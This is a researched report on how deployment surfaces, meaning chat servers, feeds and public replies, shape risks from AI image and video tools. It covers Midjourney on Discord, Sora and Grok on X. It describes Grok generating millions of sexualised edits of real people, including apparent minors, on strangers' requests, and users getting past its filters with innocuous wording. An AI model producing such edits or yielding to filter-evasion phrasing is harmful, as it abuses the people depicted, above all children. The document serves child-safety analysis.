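# AI Tools on Social Platforms and Community Servers: How the Deployment Surface Puts Vulnerable Users at Risk

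## Models, deployment surfaces and vulnerable users

Generative AI tools produce text, pictures, audio or video on request. A person can use them alone in an app, or inside a social network, a messaging app or a community server, which is a chat space that members run on a service such as Discord. In these shared spaces, other people may read the request, see the result, copy it, or write to the person who made it.

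Developers mostly assess the safety of such tools by examining the AI itself. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, lists the usual methods as benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) and content filters. These methods examine what the AI produces but give little information about who else is present when somebody uses it. Some of the risk to children and other vulnerable people comes from the other people present.

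The *model* is the trained AI that turns an input into text, an image, audio or video. The *deployment surface* is where and how people reach a model, including who else is there, who can see what, the default settings and the moderation. One model can have many surfaces. The *host platform* is the social network, messaging app or chat server that an AI tool runs inside. The *integrator* is the company or person who builds the model into a product or a bot (an automated account), and may be neither the model's developer nor the host platform. In a *standalone app*, a person deals only with the AI tool, outside any social platform.

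### The path of a request

When a member of a chat server types a command asking an image bot for a picture, the host platform handles the message first. It has already determined who may join the server, the member's presumed age and who can read messages in the room. The platform passes the message to the integrator's software, which adds instructions that the user normally never sees, such as those about the bot's character or subjects to avoid. Some bots also add recent messages from the room, so other people's words become part of the input.

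The model therefore receives instructions from several parties at once, and they may conflict. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes a "chain of command" for resolving such conflicts among its own instructions, those of developers (called integrators here) and those of users.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for an image generator, describes filters before and after the image model. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A separate safety model then checks all the input text and images and can stop the generation. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts written to produce forbidden images. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%,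 and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. OpenAI cautions that these rates do not describe ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately hostile. The rates are also per prompt, so they do not account for how many people later see a picture.

Integrators can change some of this. A company that calls OpenAI's image models from its own product can leave the filtering at the default setting, "auto", or choose "low", which is less restrictive. OpenAI's guide *Image generation* advises integrators to send an anonymised identifier for each end user but does not require it. For text, OpenAI can return moderation scores with the output, but the model still generates as normal, and the integrator has to review the scores and decide what to show. Two products built on the same model can therefore let through different content before any host platform is involved.

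A standalone app shows the resulting picture on one screen. In a chat room, the host platform shows it to every member who can read the room, perhaps including people who join later, and any of them can save it, repost it or reply. If the room has moderators, they usually act after people have already seen the picture.

Control is therefore divided among the developer, the integrator and the host platform, though one company can hold all three roles. The developer controls the model's training, its built-in filters and the terms on which others may use it. The integrator controls the added instructions, the adjustable filters and the bot's features. The host platform controls membership, visibility, private messaging, age checks and the removal of posts, though on a community server some of these powers pass to whoever runs the server.

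Incident reports give a rough idea of where things go wrong along this path. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and gave each a single main failure. They attributed 196 to the model's behaviour, which is for developers to fix, and 297 to misuse, which they assign to platforms and the controls platforms place on users. The largest group, 779 incidents, were failures in how people and organisations deployed, governed or used a system. This group is much broader than the deployment surface because it includes breaches of regulation and designs that make a chatbot seem misleadingly human. The coders also agreed only moderately on the type of failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0.80 is the usual bar for firm conclusions), and the team calls these findings provisional. The counts do not settle the dispute over how far safety is a property of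 the model. The textbook chapter *Safety* firmly holds that nobody can assure safety by analysing a model alone.

### What differs from one surface to another

Six properties of a surface matter most for the cases that follow.

- Who sees the inputs and outputs. A request can reveal as much as the result, because it may contain a photograph, a name or an account of a bad night. Visibility also works in the other direction, when a user comes across what strangers have made.
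- Who can contact the user. A post in a shared room tells strangers that an account exists and what its owner likes. If the platform allows private messages between members, one of those strangers can start a conversation.
- Who can change the instructions given to the model. On some surfaces only the developer and the integrator can. On others any user can write a character for strangers to talk to, or steer a group's bot by posting in the group.
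- What the defaults are. A tool is *public by default* if other people can see what a user makes unless the user acts, or pays, to hide it. The image generator Midjourney works this way even for pictures made in private Discord servers, according to eSafety's *Midjourney*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator.
- How the service knows a user's age. *Age assurance* is any method of checking or estimating it, from a stated birthday to an identity document. A host platform may hold an age that the integrator never receives.
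- Who moderates. It may be paid staff, software, volunteers or nobody. A volunteer who can delete a post may have no power over the bot, while the developer of the model may have no view of the room.

An invented case illustrates how much these properties can change while the model stays the same. A 14-year-old wants a picture of herself and a friend as comic-book heroes. In a standalone app, she uploads a photograph of the two of them at school and types one sentence. The model returns a harmless drawing that only she sees. The next day she gives the same photograph and sentence to a bot in a public chat room. The bot runs on the same model and produces much the same drawing, but several hundred strangers can now see the photograph, the school badge on both jumpers and her username. Other people's pictures appear above hers, and a few are gory. One member tells the bot to redo her drawing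 with fewer clothes, and the filter blocks the request. Another member sends her a private message praising the drawing and asking how old she is.

A test of the model's output would correctly pass both drawings. The blocked request shows that the model's safeguards are still useful in the chat room, but they cannot affect the private message, because it does not pass through the model.

### Content, contact and conduct risks

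Child safety researchers had terms for this kind of difference long before generative AI. Livingstone and Haddon (2009), in *EU Kids Online*, the final report of a research network covering 21 European countries, sorted online risks by the child's role. In *content* risks, the child receives mass-distributed material. In *contact* risks, the child participates in an interaction driven mostly by adults. In *conduct* risks, the child acts among peers and may start the trouble. The network combined these roles with four kinds of risk: commercial, aggressive, sexual, and risks to values. Sexual risks, for example, include pornography (content), meeting strangers and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them (contact), and making or uploading pornographic material (conduct).

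How often a risk occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the European studies that the network reviewed, teenagers reported giving out personal information most often. They reported meeting an online contact in person least often, though Livingstone and Haddon thought it arguably the most dangerous risk.

In *The 4Cs*, Livingstone and Stoilova (2021) added a fourth category to the scheme, *contract*, which absorbed the old commercial row. It covers cases in which a child is party to, or exploited by, a commercial or similar arrangement, such as terms of service that hand over personal data. (Govender, in *The 4 Cs of online safety*, explains that the statutory guidance for schools in England calls the fourth category "commerce".) Livingstone and Stoilova also reworded the older categories. A child now "experiences or is targeted by" harmful contact, because the earlier word "participant"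 could suggest that a child takes part in abuse willingly. Conduct now covers children who witness or suffer bad behaviour as well as those who join in, and it includes harmful communities, such as groups that form around self-harm. Risks to privacy, health and fair treatment span all four categories.

The revision also separates risk from harm. Risk is the probability of harm, and in Livingstone and Stoilova's example, a child who comes across pornography will not necessarily be harmed by it. Whether harm follows depends on the risk, the child, and the design and management of the digital environment. For the environment, they mention privacy settings, moderation and access to helplines, which are largely properties of the deployment surface.

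The three older categories are the most useful for AI tools, and they apply to adults too: content (what a user sees), contact (who can reach the user) and conduct (how users behave towards each other). In the invented case, the gory pictures are a content risk and the private message is a contact risk. Real cases often fit more than one category, as does the attempt to undress the drawing, which is a conduct risk if a schoolmate made the attempt and closer to a contact risk if an adult did.

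Tests of AI models deal mainly with content. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited the category definitions in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, which determine what filters look for and what evaluators measure. The audit excluded 30 categories as too loosely defined to code. Of the remaining 144, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None addressed harm that another person does to the child. The study concerned children who mention abuse at home to a chatbot, which differs from contact with a stranger in a chat room. Still, an evaluator who works only from these lists has no category for recording that a bot put a child in touch with a predator.

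### Who is vulnerable

A *vulnerable user* is someone who is more likely than the typical adult user to be harmed, or likely to be harmed more severely. Children are the clearest case. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, treats everyone under 18 as "at-risk" because their stage of development and social position expose them to more harm and leave them with little power over those who control the technology. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) adds that young people respond more strongly to cues such as empathy or authority, and so more readily treat a system as a social being. Children also depend on adults to manage things for them, and Jiao and colleagues point out that the child who is harmed is often not the person who accepted the terms or chose the settings.

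*Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026), the report by the co-chairs of a European Commission panel, lists groups of minors who may be particularly vulnerable: those from racial, ethnic and religious minorities, those who are LGBTIQ+, and those with special educational needs or existing mental health conditions. Loneliness also matters. In the British survey behind Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 16% of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend, and half of the vulnerable children who used them said it felt like talking to a friend. A child who confides in a chatbot as they would in a friend has more to lose if other people can read the conversation.

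These works deal with minors, but the same reasoning applies to two groups of adults. People in a mental health crisis may write about suicidal thoughts or abuse without considering who can read it, and on a shared surface strangers may reply as well as the bot. A crisis may last a single night, so account settings are unlikely to reflect it. Adults with cognitive impairments, such as dementia or an intellectual disability, may find it hard to tell a bot from a person, follow a privacy menu, or judge why a stranger is being kind. Age assurance doesn't protect either group, because it correctly identifies them as adults.

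*Depicted people*, those whose image or likeness appears in an AI output, need separate treatment because a tool can harm them even if they never use it. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, fed clothed photographs of female classmates into a "nudification" app and shared the resulting fake nudes in messaging groups. When the person shown is a child, such pictures are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes material made with AI. Citing this case, Jiao and colleagues observe that controls tied to the user could not have protected the girls, who never opened the app. A limit on what the app would generate, or a check that the person in the photograph had consented, might have helped. Sexualisation was the most common type of harm to individual children in their collection, at 316 of the 1,331 incidents, although they warn that press and police reports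 over-represent visible events of this kind compared with slow and private ones.

The classmate in the comic-book drawing is also a depicted person, though a more fortunate one. She agreed to have her photograph taken at school. Once it was uploaded to the chat room, several hundred strangers had a picture of her face and school badge, and she has no account there to ask for its removal.

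## Image tools that show users each other's output: Midjourney on Discord

Midjourney is a subscription service that turns written descriptions into pictures and short videos. The company behind it is both developer and integrator, because it develops the models and builds the bot that people use on Discord. Discord is the host platform, and each server on it is divided into channels, which are separate chat rooms. Midjourney started on Discord and now also has a website where people can make pictures without entering a chat room. Comparing the two gives some idea of how the presence of other users affects the risks.

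### Making a picture in a shared channel

Midjourney's *Discord Quick Start* explains how to start. New users buy a subscription and join the official server by pasting a public link into Discord. They then pick a channel labelled "general" or "newbie", since the bot does not make pictures in the server's other channels. There they type /imagine, followed by a description of the picture they want (the prompt). On first use, the bot asks them to accept the terms of service. Within a minute it posts a grid of four pictures in the channel, with buttons for picking one out, running the prompt again or producing variations.

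Everyone in the channel can see the grid, and other people's prompts and pictures appear above and below it. The channel is busy enough that Midjourney offers tips for users who lose track of their own work and suggests sending the bot direct messages (private messages between two accounts) instead. In the channel, the bot addresses its reply to the person who asked, which links her account to her request.

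Strangers can also make their own variations of her picture, because Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, make a user's content "publicly viewable and remixable" by default. She gives the company a permanent licence to display and distribute both what she enters and what the tool produces, and the licence survives the end of the agreement. Anyone who uploads a picture to the editing tool must promise that they have any necessary permission from the people shown in it, but the terms describe no check with those people.

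### Public by default, private for a price

Each picture also goes to midjourney.com, where other people may see it on the Explore page, a public gallery. This includes pictures made on private servers and, according to Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private*, in direct messages with the bot. If a family added the bot to an invitation-only server, pictures the children make with it could still appear in the gallery. Users could easily miss this, because a direct message between two people on Discord normally stays between them.

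Stealth mode hides pictures on Midjourney's website, but it is available only on the Pro and Mega plans. Sacra's *Open Models Pressure Midjourney's Low End* puts the cheapest plan at $10 a month, and All Things How lists Pro at $60 a month. By those figures, a user who wants privacy pays about six times the entry price.

Stealth mode has no effect on who can read a Discord channel. The combinations work out as follows.

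| Where the user makes the picture | Who may see it by default | Who may see it in Stealth mode |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel on the official server | Everyone in the channel; visitors to the Explore page | Everyone in the channel |
| Private Discord server | Members of that server; visitors to the Explore page | Members of that server |
| Direct message to the bot | The user; visitors to the Explore page | The user |
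| Create page on the website | The user; visitors to the Explore page | The user |

The table leaves out Midjourney's own staff. It shows that users who move from the shared channel to the website get away from the other people in the channel, but cannot stop their images from being published without the more expensive plan.

Midjourney users can't easily take back a picture they regret. According to Midjourney's *Stealth Mode*, the setting applies only to future pictures, so a user who upgrades has to make her earlier ones private by hand. She can also "trash" a picture by reacting to it with a red X, which removes it from the Discord channel and from her own pages on the website. Midjourney's *Discord Overview* warns that trashed pictures are not private. Other people may still find them on the Explore page, or open them with the web address or the job ID, the code that identifies each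 request. Users can't delete individual pictures, but they can ask the company to remove all their pictures and videos along with their account data. A teenager on a basic plan who regrets one picture can therefore either hide it incompletely or ask the company to remove everything she has made there.

### Which safeguards act on the model and which on the channel

Midjourney's rules require every picture to be "Safe For Work", with no gore, nudity or sexualised imagery, and ban any content that sexualises minors. The company enforces these rules at several stages of processing a request.

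The first safeguard blocks certain inputs before they reach the model. eSafety's guide mentions banned words, and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* say the company also blocks some uploaded images. Because the block acts on inputs, it should be equally useful in a public channel, in a direct message and on the website. The guidelines warn, however, that an input may break the rules even if the system lets it through.

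Other prompts contain words that could lead to an inappropriate picture but do not trigger a block. The bot shows the resulting pictures only to the person who asked, with a small notice that nobody else can see them. Midjourney calls these pictures *ephemeral* because they vanish when the user refreshes the page. This safeguard protects other people in the channel but not the user, so a 13-year-old who types a risky phrase, even by accident, still sees the result. It is weakened further because the pictures do not disappear in direct messages with the bot, and because Midjourney says users can make ephemeral pictures visible to others with the "show" command. It is not clear from Midjourney's description whether the system checks the pictures again at that point.

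Once a picture is in the channel, any user can flag it for a moderator to review. Community moderators can warn its maker, impose a time-out or block the account. Midjourney can also remove someone from the community without changing their access to the product, or cut off their access but let them stay in the community.

The guidelines also ask users to remove a picture from Discord with the red X if an innocent prompt produces something indecent, as sometimes happens. Since October 2025 the red X has only moved a picture to the trash, so a conscientious user can clear the channel and still leave the picture where visitors to the website might find it.

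Discord has its own filter, which blurs pictures in server channels for teenagers when its software flags them as sexual or violent. If the filter works as described, it gives a 15-year-old on the official server some protection from a stranger's gory picture that Midjourney failed to block. The filter doesn't cover the same picture on the Explore page, because Midjourney runs that page.

The best-known outside examination of these safeguards, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI tool Midjourney is letting users generate racist and conspiratorial images*, is now more than three years old. The campaign group's researchers searched the prompts and pictures that users had left in an open Discord channel and collected 100 examples of racist or conspiratorial material. The dated ones come from April to June 2023. One user had asked for "crisis actors" at a school shooting, and another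 for a realistic picture of George Floyd committing a robbery. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered Floyd in 2020. At the time of the research, Midjourney claimed to have 68 moderators and guides for a server with 17.8 million registered members, or roughly one for every 260,000. That ratio exaggerates the workload, because many members were presumably inactive.

The examples show that safeguards failed in those cases, in both the model and the channel. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers picked them out of millions of prompts. They also cover only hateful and misleading pictures, not minors or contact between users. Since 2023, when people had to use Discord to make a picture, Midjourney has made this possible on its website, archived the newbie channels numbered 11 and up on its official server, and added an editing tool with a warning that it will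 take "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people. The 2023 findings are evidence of how the system worked then, and a new search would be needed to measure how often such pictures appear now.

### From a shared server to a private message

None of these safeguards covers what two users say to each other in private. According to Discord, anyone who shares a server with a user can, by default, send that user a direct message. Someone who joins Midjourney's server could therefore receive messages from millions of people, while on a small server run by friends she could receive them from only a few, most of whom she knows.

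A user can close this route in a few steps.

- Turn off direct messages from server members. Discord then asks whether to apply the change to the servers she has already joined. (ConnectSafely's *Parent’s Guide to Discord* (2024), from a safety organisation that Discord helps to fund, warned that the change affected only new servers, so older advice may be out of date here.)
- Restrict friend requests. The options are everyone, friends of friends, and members of shared servers. Someone who deselects "server members" can receive requests only from people with whom she has a friend in common.
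- Keep message requests on. With this setting, a message from somebody who is not a friend goes into a separate folder, and the two cannot chat until she accepts.

These settings are in Discord's menus, and Midjourney can't change them for a user. They also stay the same if she moves from the shared channel to a private chat with the bot, as long as she stays in the server.

### Minimum ages and age checks

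Midjourney and Discord both set the minimum age at 13, or higher where the law requires it. Separate rules may also apply, such as Australia's age limit for accounts on certain social media platforms. The two services handle the minimum age differently. Midjourney's terms require users to confirm that they are at least 13 and have reached their country's age of digital consent. If they are too young to accept the terms themselves, a parent must do so and becomes responsible for what they do on the service. The terms don't describe any way of checking this. The paid subscription probably does more to keep children out, though a parent who pays for a drawing tool may not realise that it comes with a chat room. Midjourney aims for "PG-13 and family friendly" output but doesn't guarantee that it will be suitable.

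Discord long relied on the date of birth people entered at sign-up. In February 2026 it postponed a plan for worldwide age assurance after users objected, and on 22 September it announced a revised version. Washenko (2026) reported the launch that day in *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*. Software now sorts accounts into an adult group, a teen group (13 to 17) and an unconfirmed group. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, what kinds of servers the user has joined and whether a payment method is on file. Discord says the system does not read messages. Users the software has not recognised as adults can confirm their age with a credit card, an identity document or a video selfie, among other methods. Discord expects that more than 90% of users will never need to do this.

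Discord claims that its age estimates are comparable in accuracy to biometric methods, but concedes that they will put a small percentage of accounts in the wrong group. For child safety, the serious error is classifying a teenager as an adult. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so even a small percentage could be a large number of people, and a teenager in the adult group has little reason to complain. Accounts in the unconfirmed group start with restrictions, which is safer for new users.

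The teen protections are substantial. In the United Kingdom, Discord does not use its estimation software and applies the protections to every user who has not confirmed being an adult. It says the protections there include the following.

- Message requests are on, and only a confirmed adult can turn them off.
- If a stranger sends a picture or video that the filter flags as sensitive, Discord blocks it. It blurs flagged media from friends and in server channels.
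- Servers and channels marked as adults-only are closed.
- Only friends can see the user's full profile and current activity, though the user can change this.
- The user gets a warning before accepting a friend request from an unfamiliar person. Discord counts people as unfamiliar if they have no friend in common with the user and share no server of fewer than 200 members. A stranger from Midjourney's server therefore counts as unfamiliar.

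Teenagers outside the UK get similar protections, with regional differences. These defaults partly address an earlier criticism in *What Parents Need to Know About Discord* (Vance, 2025) that children could undo protective settings without their parents' permission. Teenagers in the UK can no longer do this with message requests or the media filters.

Even so, the defaults only partly prevent strangers from contacting minors. Teenagers can join any server that is not restricted to adults, and Midjourney's rules admit them from age 13. A message request delays contact until the teenager accepts, but the 14-year-old in the comic-book example might well accept a message that praised her drawing. The content filters check images and videos but not text, so they would not catch a friendly question about her age. However, a separate Discord system may show a teenager a safety alert, with a link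 to block the sender, when someone messages them for the first time.

Discord hides a user's age group from other members. This sensibly keeps an adult looking for minors from finding it on a profile, but it also keeps a community moderator in the newbie channel from seeing it. Discord promises that "nothing changes" for people in the adult group, which includes vulnerable adults.

### How much harm has occurred

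There is little public evidence that minors have been harmed through Midjourney's server. The argument that they could be harmed rests mainly on how the server works. It admits teenagers, shows their output to strangers, and creates the shared membership that Discord's messaging rules depend on. Neither company's user guidance gives the number of minors on the server or of harmful messages that started there.

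There is more evidence about Discord as a whole, though most of it consists of allegations. On 15 October 2026 Florida's attorney general sued the company, claiming that it does too little to protect minors from sexual predators (WLRN, *Florida AG Uthmeier files suit against Discord*, 2026). The suit also attacks Discord's claims about child safety and age verification (McConvey, *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*, 2026). In July an anonymous plaintiff had sued Discord and Meta, alleging that Discord refused to introduce age checks because it wanted to keep sign-up easy (Stan, *Discord and Meta sued as products, not as publishers*, 2026). Brazil's government is also suing Discord, for 500 million reais in damages (Claims Journal, *Brazil Seeks $97 Million From App Discord Over User Protections*, 2026).

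If the American allegations hold up, they would show that predators move from shared servers to private messages, but not how often they start at an image bot. A gaming server with active voice chat may well give a predator more opportunity than a fast-moving feed of pictures. The subscription fee may also mean that Midjourney's server has an unusually high share of adults for Discord. For now, it is reasonable to treat predatory contact through this server as a plausible risk of unknown size, and unintended publication as a certainty, because the company's documentation describes it.

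### The case for openness

Midjourney calls itself an "open-by-default community", and there are good reasons for an image tool to work in public. Users can learn from each other. Good results depend on the wording of the prompt, and eSafety notes that experienced users write very detailed prompts that may specify the lighting, the colours or even the type of camera. A beginner who sees such a prompt next to its result learns faster than she would from a manual, and she can make her own variation to see what changing a word does. Company is also pleasant, and a lonely teenager might get more from making pictures among other people than from making them alone.

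This is a strong argument for having public channels, but a weaker one for making everything public unless the user pays. When someone sends the bot a request by direct message, beginners in the channel don't see it and can't learn from it, yet the picture may still go into the gallery. Midjourney could instead ask each user whether to publish, or require consent only for pictures from direct messages. Since most users leave default settings alone, fewer would then share their pictures, and the gallery would be less useful. This loss has to be weighed against publishing pictures that their makers never meant to make public.

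The other argument is that openness exposes abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could do its research only because the prompts were in an open channel. Members can also report what they see, which gives a small company many more people watching for abuse.

Visibility also has limits as a safeguard. It helped the researchers find the pictures, but only after the bot had made them and other members could have seen them. Midjourney's staff do not need it, because they can see the prompts anyway, and the company's rules already apply to direct messages and Stealth mode. Visibility does let outsiders scrutinize what users make, but Midjourney could also allow this by giving vetted researchers access to records without usernames. The price of Stealth mode also weakens this scrutiny. An adult who wants to hide dubious pictures from other members can pay for the Pro plan and work in direct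 messages, while a teenager on the cheapest plan cannot hide an embarrassing one. Outsiders also cannot see when an adult reads a public prompt and then messages its author privately.

The best compromise is probably to keep the shared channels for people who choose to work in them and make pictures private by default everywhere else. This would preserve most of the learning and outside scrutiny. People who meet in the channels could still message each other privately, which only Discord and its users can prevent.

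### A feed of AI video: Sora

OpenAI's Sora app combined an AI tool with a different kind of public feed, where people could scroll through AI-generated videos as they would on TikTok. It launched with the Sora 2 video model on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* dates the end of the app and website to 26 April 2026, and set 24 September for the end of the API that let other companies use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to the computing power that Sora consumed, so safety does not seem to have been the reason. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was planning to bring it back.

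While the Sora app was running, Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that rates media for families, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. Much of the criticism concerned "cameos", which let users upload their face and voice to appear in videos. Once a user shared their cameo, others could put them into new scenes. A classmate could therefore remix a person's likeness, whereas on Midjourney strangers can remix the pictures a person has made. Sora had measures to stop people downloading videos of others' cameos, but the assessors found them easy to get around. Parents could switch off direct messages, the personalised feed and continuous scrolling, but they could not see who had access to their child's cameo.

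The model was also at fault. The assessors found that it would make cheerful videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders without offering any help or warning. A month later, Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reported that teen accounts could generate videos of school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. A stricter model would have blocked most of those videos, in a feed or anywhere else. It would have been less effective against a harmless-looking clip that put a real teenager in a scene she had never agreed to, because the cruelty may be obvious only to people who know her.

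Common Sense Media tests products by simulating how young people use them. This can show what an app allows, but not how many teenagers it harms. The assessment came out 23 days after the launch, and the app closed about six months later.

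## Image editing inside public replies: Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Anyone on the social network X can address its account, @Grok, in a public conversation, and it answers there. Around New Year 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs on X, and within two weeks it had posted millions of sexualised pictures. The person most exposed was the one depicted, who may never have used Grok, whereas on Midjourney's server it is usually the person who makes the picture.

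xAI developed Grok and integrated it into X, which its sister company X Corp. ran, so one corporate group controlled the whole path of a request. Both companies have belonged to Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

### From a photograph to a public reply

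The Privacy Commissioner of Canada distinguishes three ways to reach Grok in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law.

- The @Grok account. A user mentions it in a thread, and it replies in the same thread. If the thread is public, so is any picture it makes.
- Grok on X, a chatbot inside X's own app and website. Other people can see the results only if the user shares a link.
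- Standalone Grok, a separate app and the website grok.com. Results are private there too unless the user shares them.

Most of the abuse happened through @Grok. For example, a woman posts a holiday photograph, and a stranger replies, mentioning @Grok and telling it to put her in a bikini. The bot edits the photograph from her post and publishes the result in the thread, where she, her followers and strangers can see it.

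*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for a picture. The first two percentages include people who only wanted a question answered, so they do not give the exact share for image edits, but they show that people usually called on Grok under someone else's post.

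Bouchaud found teenagers, mostly girls, who had posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Other users then gave the bot their own instructions in the comments. Under one girl's post, they asked for a "tiny black bikini", an SS uniform and a sexually explicit scene, and Grok produced all of them. No filter blocked these requests, unlike in the comic-book example, where one stopped a stranger who wanted fewer clothes.

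### What X contributed

People using Grok on X already have a picture in front of them, usually with the person's name beside it, whereas someone using a separate "nudification" app has to find a picture and upload it. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI made editing easier still by adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including other people's. The button took users to grok.com, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it on X.

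X also supplied an audience, which for many victims may have included friends, colleagues or classmates. Only 6% of the 20,000 Grok images that Bouchaud analysed showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

Anyone reading a thread could see both the instruction and the result, and so learn how to do the same. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. This fourteenfold rise came without a new model. @Grok had been able to edit photographs since about April 2025 and had used the same image model, Grok Imagine, since July. The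 new button had been live for about a week when Musk posted. The timing suggests that imitation drove much of the surge, though the requests were spreading before Musk joined in.

Finally, X spread the pictures. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the company's highest engagement ever. Bier did not mention the images, and other events may have contributed. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a single edited picture, but the forum took years to build its collection.

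### How the model's safeguards failed

The model turned the photographs into realistic fakes. One improvement in xAI's Grok Imagine was that edited pictures kept the original person's face more faithfully. This helps with harmless edits, such as birthday cards, but it also makes fake nudes more convincing.

The model's own safeguards also failed. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that its input and output filters included classifiers that looked for words such as "child", and lists of known abuse images. Such lists cannot catch newly made images. According to xAI and X, "adversarial users" got past the filters with innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss". That may explain some cases, but the users Bouchaud describes asked directly for a bikini, and one asked for sexual acts in plain words.

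xAI had also chosen to be more permissive than its competitors. It marketed a "spicy mode" for sexual material. Virginia's attorney general, who sued the Musk companies in November 2026, alleges that the published system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, judged its "nudified" images far more explicit than those from the average accessible model.

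Refusing to put real people in revealing clothes would have prevented most of the sexualised edits on every surface. The model would still have accepted the request for the SS uniform, and another user's request to turn the same girl into an "obese orc with Down syndrome". A filter for sexual content would not be expected to block the orc picture, and most of the cruelty comes from posting it under a teenager's own photograph.

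### The fixes of January 2026

An early warning came in May 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites the article. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, and X started its crisis protocol the same day. The first technical restrictions came 11 days later, and the Canadian commissioner called this insufficient and untimely.

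The restrictions reached the three surfaces at different times.

| Period | @Grok replies | Grok elsewhere on X | Standalone app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 January | Anyone could edit pictures | Anyone could edit pictures | Anyone could edit pictures |
| 8 to 14 January | Paying users only; xAI says it also blocked sexualised edits of identifiable people | Still open to non-paying users | Still open to non-paying users |
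| From 14 January | X announces a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users | xAI says it applied its block here too; X adds blocks by country | xAI says it applied its block here too; testers could still make nudes |

The paywall covered only public requests to the bot. TechSpot pointed out that non-paying users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app. Virginia's attorney general argues that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research organisation, argues in *Grok'd* that subscriptions can help because they make users traceable, provided that the company also installs effective safeguards.

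X announced the second round on 14 January. Besides the ban for the @Grok account, X promised to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes wherever that is illegal (Matthews, 2026, *The Washington Times*). Verge journalists could still make such edits the next day. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

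Even so, the fixes on X had a large effect. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of @Grok's images with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall came before the second round of fixes could have had much effect. The paywall and xAI's first block started on the same day, so it isn't possible to tell which did more. Some users may also have stopped because of the threat of prosecution.

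AI Forensics could still use the standalone app and website to make content showing full nudity and sexual acts, which was far more explicit than anything Grok produced on X. On 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors. According to the Centre for Information Resilience, the website required no login, bank card or identity check, and any age check was a tick-box. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter from The Verge had Grok undress him in photographs, free of charge, on the app, the website and the chatbot inside X.

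These results are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it extended its block to every surface on 14 January. It may have done so and found that the block worked badly. The Canadian commissioner noted that xAI gave no figures showing that its measures worked on the standalone service. Pictures made there are private at first, but the user can download and post them anywhere.

### How many pictures Grok posted

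The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that @Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. Its researchers classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

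The group's exact totals imply 4.62 million images, so each of the 20,000 sampled images represents about 231 posted ones. Multiplying a count from the sample by that number gives the estimate for all posted images.

- All sexualised images: 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million, or 65% of the total.
- Sexualised images that appeared to show children: 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300, or 0.5% of the total.

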